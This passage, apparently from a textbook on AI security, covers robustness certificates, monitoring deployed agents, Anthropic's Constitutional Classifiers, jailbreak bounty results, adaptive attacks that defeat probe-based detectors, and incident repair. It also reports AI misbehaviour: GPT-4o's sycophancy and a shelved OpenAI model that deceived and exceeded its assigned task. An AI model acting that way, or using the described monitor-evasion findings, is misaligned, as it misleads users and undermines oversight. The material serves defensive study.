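Either method can produce a robustness certificate, a guarantee that a model's output stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given one. This is a mathematical result, unlike certification, in which an authorised body vouches for a product. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such a guarantee does not yet make a model secure.

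A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but a stable answer may be wrong. With σ = 0.5, a classifier that ignored its input and gave the same class with a probability of 0.75 would get a radius of about 0.34 for every image. A malware detector built this way could have a certificate for each file it wrongly called harmless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the radius of that certificate to measure the strength of an attack. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by counting only correct answers, but a company using the model doesn't know the correct answer to each new input.

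The changes a certificate covers also depend on how distance is measured. In the worked example, changing every colour value by one grey level gives a total distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16 even though nobody would notice the change. Rotating or shifting a picture may also change many values at once. A certificate against altered inputs does not protect against someone stealing a copy of the model or planting a backdoor during training.

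Cullen and colleagues think the words "guarantee" and "certified defence" can lead people to expect much broader protection than a certificate provides and to neglect other safeguards. Attackers can even use certificates to rule out changes that are not worth trying, so the researchers recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the replies that a partial improvement still improves security, and that certificates are currently for technical users and that easier and wider use can come later. They accept that partial protection has value, but answer that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that managers who rely on those users' reports may not understand them.

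A better argument for certification is that a valid certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including future ones, whereas adaptive attackers got past all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The certified wrong answers are consistent with this guarantee. If g classifies the original image correctly with a certified radius of 1.16, no smaller change can make it wrong. An attacked image with a certificate for the wrong class must have come from an original that g already got wrong, or from one whose radius was smaller than the attacker's change.

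This reply is convincing when something limits the size of the change, as with small errors in a sensor. It is much weaker for malware, because an attacker can add any amount of text to a file, as the Cylance researchers did. It is therefore fair to call a result "certified" only if it is reported with the distance measure, the radius and the share of correct answers that have the guarantee.

### Why language models are harder

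Model size is one obstacle to proofs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that their verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they analyse it layer by layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of early layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still need a suitable property to prove.

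Robustness is difficult to define for text because there is no agreed measure of distance between texts. "Send Ana the contract" and "Never send Ana the contract" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two messages with no words in common can ask for the same thing. Trying every message is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case, unless the set of permitted texts has a structure the verifier can exploit.

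Researchers often instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. The 2026 competition included a test of this kind, using questions to chatbots about medicine and about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into embeddings of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them. The verifier then had to determine whether a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN resolved all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

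These results are hard to translate back into language. A counterexample is a point in the box that no sentence may produce, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box. Ladner and Althoff built similar sets from synonyms and found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation.

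The larger problem is that nobody has formally specified what the model should do. Robustness only requires an answer to stay the same, but the email agent's answers should change when customers ask for different things. An engineer could prove that a reply never contains a particular sentence from a contract, but the agent could still reveal the terms in other words. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is correct about the world. The second would require a formal description of the world, which the paper doesn't attempt.

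Requirements are easier to state exactly for written software than for learned systems. A program that sorts a list, for example, must return the same items in order. For larger programs, engineers write contracts, which state what must be true before and after each part runs. *ConVer* (2026) has language models draft these contracts for a verifier to check. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 7 of 11 programs with difficult loops or recursion.

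Engineers can also prove useful properties of a program without describing its whole purpose. The proofs for the 123 libraries establish that the tested code exits normally. The same property means very little for a language model, which can finish its calculation without an error and still produce a reply that gives away a contract. ACAS Xu was unusual among learned systems because its inputs were a few physical quantities and its designers had a table of the advice they wanted it to give.

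Proofs can still help with the ordinary software around a language model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* attaches conditions to each action an agent takes and uses the proof checker Lean to verify them. A company could use this approach to prove that its email agent never sends a message to an unapproved address, whatever the model writes.

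## Monitoring behaviour in operation

Even if a company proves that its email agent sends email only to approved addresses, it still has to find out what the agent writes. Customers, documents and attackers also change after the last test, so the company has to keep monitoring the agent while it is in use.

A security operations team monitors infrastructure by watching logins, running processes and network traffic, where a break-in is likely to leave traces. All three look normal when a stranger persuades the agent by email to disclose a contract.

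To notice this leak, the team also needs records of the agent's inputs (the email and every document the agent opened), its decisions (the draft reply and the model version that wrote it), its tool calls and the outcome, such as a complaint or a reversed refund. The records need a shared reference number so that an analyst can follow one email from arrival to outcome. They will also contain customers' messages and contract terms, so the team must protect the log too.

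*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies, 36 of them from less formal sources such as blogs and white papers. Model performance and changes in the input data were among the most common things to monitor. Only one study tracked business results such as user satisfaction. Most of the studies that name a technique concern models that sort inputs into classes or predict numbers, and only about 13 per cent tested their ideas in industry. The review is therefore a better guide to the available methods than to how well they work on agents.

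### How the main monitors work

A test for distribution shift compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, often the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common in the review, does this for one measurement at a time, such as the length of an email. For each length x, it finds the share of emails in each batch that are no longer than x, then takes the largest difference between the two shares:

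D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

Suppose 30 per cent of last quarter's emails had 50 words or fewer, and 45 per cent of this week's do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is then at least 0.15. With a thousand emails in each batch, chance alone would push D above about 0.06 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 100,000 emails in each batch, that threshold falls to about 0.006, and the test will flag differences too small to matter. Monitoring can also miss changes that do matter. If Finnish emails grow from 1 to 4 per cent of the mail, a measure averaged over all the mail may hardly change, although the agent could be misreading every Finnish message.

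Tests on inputs also miss concept drift, which is a change in the right answer to the same input. For example, if the company shortens its returns period, customers keep asking the same questions, but the agent's old answers are now wrong.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs check one message at a time. Some measure how far it is from the training examples. For a single measurement, this distance can be the number of standard deviations from the average. If emails average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, a 360-word email is six standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance does the same for many measurements and accounts for correlations between them. Other detectors use the model's own confidence, or check whether a second model disagrees with it. Both methods can miss an unfamiliar input such as a Finnish invoice, since a model may be confidently wrong and two models may make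 the same mistake. A politely worded prompt injection may resemble the training examples too closely to be detected as unfamiliar.

Screening classifiers flag text that resembles known kinds of harm, rather than text that is unusual. Developers train them on examples of permitted and forbidden text, then run them on the model's inputs, its outputs, or both.

Fixed rules on actions need no training. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a rule that triggers the brakes when an object comes within a set distance. A rule for the email agent could raise an alert if the agent opens more than five contracts in an hour, even though the policy permits each opening. Fixed rules cover only harm that somebody anticipated.

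### Correct answers that arrive late or never

The most obvious thing to monitor is how often the system is right, but this requires knowing the correct answers, or ground truth. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The email agent's owner might hear about a wrong delivery date within a week but never hear about a leaked contract.

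Errors accumulate during the delay. If an update makes an email agent misquote the returns policy and the first disputes arrive after 30 days, the faulty version will already have sent 30,000 replies at a thousand a day. The disputes are also a biased sample of the errors, because customers who are wrongly denied a refund complain and those who wrongly receive one seldom do.

Naveed and colleagues observe that academic studies often assume the correct answers are available. Less formal sources cited a shortage of correct answers as a reason for monitoring nearly three times as often as academic studies did. Nearly half of all the studies describe methods that use substitutes for correct answers, such as input shift or the model's confidence. These substitutes can only suggest that accuracy has changed, because inputs can shift without reducing accuracy, and the model can become less accurate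 even when its inputs look the same.

A company can get some verified data on its system's errors by having employees check a random sample of replies. If they check 50 a day and one reply in 100 is bad, they will find a bad one about every two days. If one in 10,000 is bad, it will take them about 200 days. Sampling therefore works for common errors, but rare ones, including most attacks, call for a monitor that examines every message.

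### Ten attacks in a million messages

Suppose a monitor screens a million messages, of which ten are attacks. It detects 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.4 per cent of harmless messages. The expected numbers are

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

Only about one alarm in 420 is real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 330 hours to find nine or ten attacks. People tend to assume that an alarm is probably real if the monitor detects 95 per cent of attacks. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and it comes from ignoring how rare attacks are.

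The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Raising the detection rate, d, to 100 per cent would barely help, because there would still be about 4,000 false alarms for ten true ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate, f, to 0.001 per cent would leave ten false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real.

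In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied base-rate reasoning to computer networks. He considered a small site with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If there were a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention. He assumed the numbers of intrusions and predicted the officer's reaction, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event.

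The absence of alarms is also weak evidence of security. In the example of a million messages, a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999 per cent of them correctly. To find out whether its monitor works, the company has to send it test attacks from time to time.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) asked why network operators used so few of the many learned intrusion detectors that researchers had built. Machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples, but researchers were using it to find new attacks by flagging anything abnormal. Real network traffic varies enormously, so most abnormal traffic is harmless. When an alarm shows only that something is unusual, the operator has to work out what it means, and each false alarm wastes far more effort than a bad film recommendation. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to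 aim each detector at a narrow, well-understood threat. Detectors of unfamiliar emails have the same problem, which is a good reason to use them for sending odd messages to a person and not for identifying attackers.

A larger share of alarms can be real when the monitor is looking for failures that occur without an attacker, because these can be much more common. If one message in a thousand leads to a bad reply, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 4,000 false alarms for every 950 true ones, so roughly one alarm in five would be real.

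### Adding a second check

A company can pass every alarm to a slower, more careful checker before involving a person. Suppose the checker recognises 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. It would leave 40 of the 4,000 false alarms and about 9 of the 9.5 true ones. Nearly one in five of the remaining alarms would be real, and an analyst could deal with all 49 in a morning.

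That result depends on the checker making different mistakes from the screen, because the screen has already flagged every harmless message the checker receives. If the checker wrongly flags 20 per cent of them, 800 false alarms remain and only about one alarm in 90 is real.

The checker also can't catch an attack that the screen has passed as safe. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence that at first protected the model only when a classifier judged a request risky. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

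Another solution is to make the screen much more sensitive, so that it misses fewer attacks. It can flag 5 per cent of all messages without annoying anyone, because flagged messages are checked further rather than refused.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses this arrangement to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. The approach starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many examples of each kind, and a program translates and rephrases them and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Developers then train classifiers on the results. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's request and another scored the answer after every token,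 so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent and increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in the full paper that the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it would affect students and chemists most.

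The thousands of hours of human attacks mentioned in the paper's title tested an earlier prototype. An estimated 3,000 hours or more were spent by 183 active participants trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, although they could earn up to $15,000. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues also found an ordinary software bug in the set-up that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

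In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial made attacks easier in some ways, because an automatic grader showed participants how they were doing and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Even so, it is better evidence than the 4.4 per cent figure, which came from a fixed set of prompts rather than adaptive attackers.

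In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. A linear probe screens each exchange first, applying a weighted sum, like the simple spam filter's, to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. For a medium-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less in their judgements than two separate classifiers did, which makes the probe more useful as a second check.

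| System | Added computation (first generation = 100) | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

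An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required.

The savings in computation are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the rate in the table's top row, 198,000 queries would reveal three or four serious weaknesses on average, but would reveal one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front.

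During a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 further checks and 500 refusals. If ten of the million were attacks, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be of harmless requests. This is tolerable when users can get past a refusal by rephrasing an innocent question, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anybody.

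These classifiers also guard against one narrow class of harm, much as Sommer and Paxson advised. The email agent's owner would have to write a different constitution and define "confidential" in it, which is harder than defining "chemical weapon".

### Attacks on the monitors

A learned monitor can have behavioural failures of its own, and an attacker can look for them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) tested four published detectors that read a model's internal numbers, and their own new detector, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. The attackers knew everything about the model and the detector. The team separately measured false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

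| Detector | Attacks caught, Llama 2 | Attacks caught, Vicuna | False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 2% |

SelfDefend, which uses another language model as the detector, flagged 55 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Adding such prompts to its training data as harmless examples reduced this to 26 per cent. The same remedy lowered SaP's detection rate on ordinary jailbreaks from 73 to 41 per cent.

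MTK's better results come from attacks that its own designers devised, so other attackers may succeed more often. Both target models are also small and old. Still, the collapse of the other four is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that internal probes are "harder to fool". The most likely explanation is a difference in threat models, since these attackers could read the target model's parameters and its probe, while Claude's users can't read either. If so, part of the protection that Claude's probe provides depends on keeping it secret.

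Secrecy also offers limited protection. Bayoumi and colleagues marked the user's text as data and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, review each of its own answers before release. With one fixed attempt per harmful request, attacks succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unprotected model. With ten attempts, the success rate against the protected model was 45 per cent. In a smaller test, an attacker who never saw the model's replies, and learned only that each attempt had failed, still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests. Most of the attacker's gain came from being able to try again. Across the two models tested, the protection also raised wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

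Limiting how often someone can try is therefore more useful than hiding the reason for a refusal. For the email agent, the company could count flagged messages per sender, although a determined attacker will use several addresses.

### What an alert should trigger

An alert that is usually wrong can still justify a cheap and reversible action. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss if the company ignores a real one, and H the cost of holding up a harmless email. Holding the reply is worthwhile when

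p · L > (1 − p) · H

In the example with ten attacks in a million, p is about 0.24 per cent, so L must be at least about 420 times H. If each needless delay costs the company €5 in staff time and goodwill, holding every flagged reply makes sense once a leak would cost more than about €2,100. Leaking a supplier's contract could easily cost that much. The same alert would not justify shutting down the mailbox, because H would then be thousands of euros.

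The response should therefore depend on the kind of alert. The company might agree on a plan like this before the agent goes into use:

| Alert | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply contains contract text and the recipient isn't approved | Block the reply | A security analyst |
| The screen and the second check both flag an email | Hold the reply | A customer-service employee who can see the email, the draft and the documents used |
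| An email is unlike the training data | Pass it to a person | The same employee, who answers it |
| The mix of languages or topics has shifted | None | The manager responsible for the agent, who orders a larger sample of replies to be checked |
| One sender triggers repeated flags, or the agent opens many contracts in an hour | Withdraw the agent's access to contracts | The security analyst on call |

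Choosing the thresholds is a business decision as well as a technical one, because a lower threshold catches more leaks but delays more customers. The manager accountable for both kinds of harm should make the decision, using estimates from the security team. A default setting reflects the traffic and losses of the supplier's other customers.

Naveed and colleagues distinguish manual monitoring, in which engineers inspect the system periodically or rely on users' reports, from automated monitoring, which may or may not involve a person. An agent can send hundreds of replies before an analyst opens the first alert, so an automatic response has to contain the harm until someone looks. The analyst on call also needs authority to suspend the agent on suspicion alone, without waiting for the manager. If the records then show that contract terms have left the company, the alert becomes an incident,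 and the company has to repair the agent and tell the people affected.

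## Repair, incident response and disclosure

When the company learns from its records that the email agent has sent a supplier's contract to a stranger, it has to prevent another leak, often before anyone understands what caused the first. Apache's users could remove the double-free bug by installing version 2.4.67. No comparable update exists for the email agent, because its tendency to obey strangers isn't in any line of code, and changing its parameters may also change replies that have nothing to do with contracts.

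Correcting one error in a learned system can change its other decisions. Suppose the simple spam filter blocks messages that score above 5, and a scam containing the word "urgent" gets through with 4.5. Raising that word's weight from 1 to 1.6 lifts the scam to 5.1, so the filter blocks it. The change also lifts a customer's genuine message containing "urgent" from 4.6 to 5.2, so the filter blocks that too. An engineer can predict this because the filter has one weight per word. Retraining a language model can adjust billions of parameters at once, and nobody can list in advance which replies will change.

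Before changing anything, the company should save the stranger's email, the documents the agent opened, its instructions and the exact model version. It can then replay the email in a test copy of the agent that can't send mail. If the agent leaks the contract in 9 of 20 runs, the company can compare that rate with later results. These steps are urgent because the model's supplier may replace the faulty version in an update, after which nobody can reproduce the leak.

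### Four repairs compared

The company can add a filter, narrow the agent's permissions, have the model retrained, or go back to an earlier version. The times in this table are rough.

| Repair | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that blocks certain emails or replies | Hours for a fixed rule, days or weeks for a learned classifier | Attacks that resemble those already seen | Blocks some honest messages |
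| Narrower permission, such as no access to contracts | Minutes to hours | Every leak of a contract through the agent, whatever the cause | Customers can't ask about their own contracts |
| Retraining | Days to months | Uncertain beyond the training examples | May change any other behaviour, so earlier test results lapse |
| Rollback to an earlier version, or withdrawal of the agent | Minutes to a day if the old version is ready | Rollback removes faults that the update introduced; withdrawal stops everything | Rollback loses the update's improvements and brings back old faults; withdrawal ends the service |

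Restricting what a system is allowed to do is usually the best first step because it works before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Waymo did something similar after finding that its software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to a recall letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, while engineers were still developing a permanent fix.

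A filter is nearly as quick but easier to evade, since the stranger can reword the email. Rollback helps only if an earlier version lacked the fault, so it won't help if the agent has always obeyed strangers. A developer can withdraw the model but can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

Only retraining tries to change the behaviour itself, so the company needs to know how far its effects extend.

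### Whether retraining removes the failure or only its examples

The most direct evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which describes retraining older Claude models that had misbehaved in a test built on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Broader training generalised better. Teaching a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

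One plausible reason is that a model trained on near-copies of a test can do well by recognising the situation, which doesn't help when the situation looks different. If so, retraining the email agent on last month's malicious emails is the weakest version of this repair. But the experiments used older models from a single developer, and audits can miss failures too.

Removing material before training also has limits. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5 to 81 per cent, and its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. General programming ability probably supplies much of what the missing texts would have taught. The result is only indirect evidence about the email agent, because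 Moonshot was trying to remove a skill, which may be harder than changing when a model uses one.

The company can measure how far a repair carries over by keeping some kinds of attack out of the training data:

carry-over = (drop in failures on the kinds left out) / (drop in failures on the kinds trained on)

Suppose the agent fails on 40 per cent of each group before retraining, and on 2 per cent of the trained kinds and 30 per cent of the others afterwards. The carry-over is (40 − 30)/(40 − 2), or about 26 per cent. A team that tested only the trained kinds would think it had almost eliminated the problem.

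Side effects of retraining need a separate test because the overall failure rate can stay the same when they occur. If the agent answered 30 of 3,000 ordinary emails badly before retraining and 30 afterwards, they may be the same 30 emails or 30 different ones. The company should count the emails that went from a good reply to a bad one. Some will change this way by chance, and running the old version twice on the same emails shows how many to expect without retraining.

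### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the incident almost day by day.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The formal evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

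The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system message, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that OpenAI planned to finish the change for paying users later on 29 April.

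OpenAI could act this fast because it had a working earlier version and controlled every copy. Finding the cause was harder because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An engineer looking for a single faulty change might not have found one, because the changes may have caused the problem only in combination.

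Restoring the old version also removed the update's intended improvements. OpenAI's account gives readers little basis for checking the repair, because it reports no measurements of sycophancy before the update, during it or after the rollback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception block a launch, even when it could not quantify them well. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of this "personality bug" to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

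### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo made several rounds of repairs in 2026 to address its vehicles' trouble with freeway construction zones. The dates up to June come from the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past closure signs into construction zones six times | Detection |
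| From 20 April | A safety committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until new operating measures are in place | Decision and interim repair |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Recurrence |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again | Interim repair |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles | Decision |
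| 16 to 29 June | A software update reaches all the driverless cars; freeway trips begin to resume on 25 June | Repair |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents | Recurrence |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then pauses freeway trips everywhere | Interim repair |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls | Decision |
| 30 November | Waymo is still working on a remedy for closed lanes | Repair unfinished |

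The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo's filing lists these changes but gives no test results. It also doesn't distinguish retrained parameters from rewritten code, so the later incidents can't be used to judge retraining on its own.

The 11 failures after the June repair show that it was incomplete. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes this count from the new recall documents: eight incidents up to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The update may still have lowered the failure rate, but to find out, an analyst would need to know how many closures the cars met before and after it. Eleven failures in 200 closures would be alarming, while 11 in 200,000 would be about one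 in 18,000.

The day after the three incidents, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that its order banning this driving took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that Waymo's pause covered all its freeway markets, although the order applied only to California.

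The order also requires an outside check before the cars can return. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must give the department sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In June, according to the filing, Waymo's own committees had restricted the cars, ordered the repair and allowed them back.

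Waymo's second November recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. In one collision, a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the remedy, a software update, on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

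A completed update can still leave a fault unfixed, as an earlier Waymo recall suggests. The company's cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, sometimes after first slowing or stopping. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining two incidents there from January 2026.

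More driving and closer attention could explain part of the later count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) also reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, and that the inquiry is not a finding against the company. Even so, cars still passed school buses after the update, so having it installed on every car was poor evidence that the danger had gone.

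### Repair before release

OpenAI avoided a public repair of GPT-6.1 Astra by not releasing it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala), it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions.

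Shelving a model before release is the easiest way to withdraw it, because no customer depends on it yet. OpenAI still gave up a model it had described as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. The decision fits the company's promise after the GPT-4o incident to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, though one case isn't enough to tell how consistently it applies that rule.

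Shelving the model protects customers but doesn't repair it, and employees may still use it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that development also has to be safe inside the company. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging but doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

### Numbers and scores for AI flaws

Once a company has contained a failure, other users of the same model or product may need to know about it. The CVE catalogue is the obvious place to record the flaw, but it only covers flaws that let someone break a security policy. EchoLeak qualified, but a flaw that makes an agent misquote delivery dates normally wouldn't, even if the errors cost customers more than a leak would.

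A record should also list the affected versions. This is difficult when a supplier updates a hosted model without changing its name, because customers who use the model in different weeks may be using different parameters.

Attacks that work only sometimes are hard to score for severity. CVSS version 3.1 has a single input for this, attack complexity, which is "low" if an attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Suppose a stranger can obtain confidential documents from the email agent without logging in or needing an employee's help, but can't alter or disrupt anything. The leak scores 7.5 (high severity) with low complexity and 5.9 (medium severity) with high complexity. Version 4.0 adds an input called attack requirements, whose definition explicitly covers attacks that may need several attempts, but it too has only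 two settings.

Two settings for attack complexity are too few for a learned system. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in 5,000 attempts could both count as high complexity. If an attacker sends 100 emails and each attempt is independent, the first attack is almost certain to succeed at least once, while the second has about a 2 per cent chance. A useful record would therefore give the success rate per attempt, the number of runs used to measure it and any limit on how often an attacker can try.

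### Flaw reports and legal protection for testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI systems, covering safety problems and other harmful behaviour as well as security. The reporter identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explains which policy or reasonable expectation it violates. The reporter can also estimate how common the flaw is. For the email agent, a reporter might state that the reply contained contract terms in 9 of 20 runs, and attach the email and the instructions that the agent broke.

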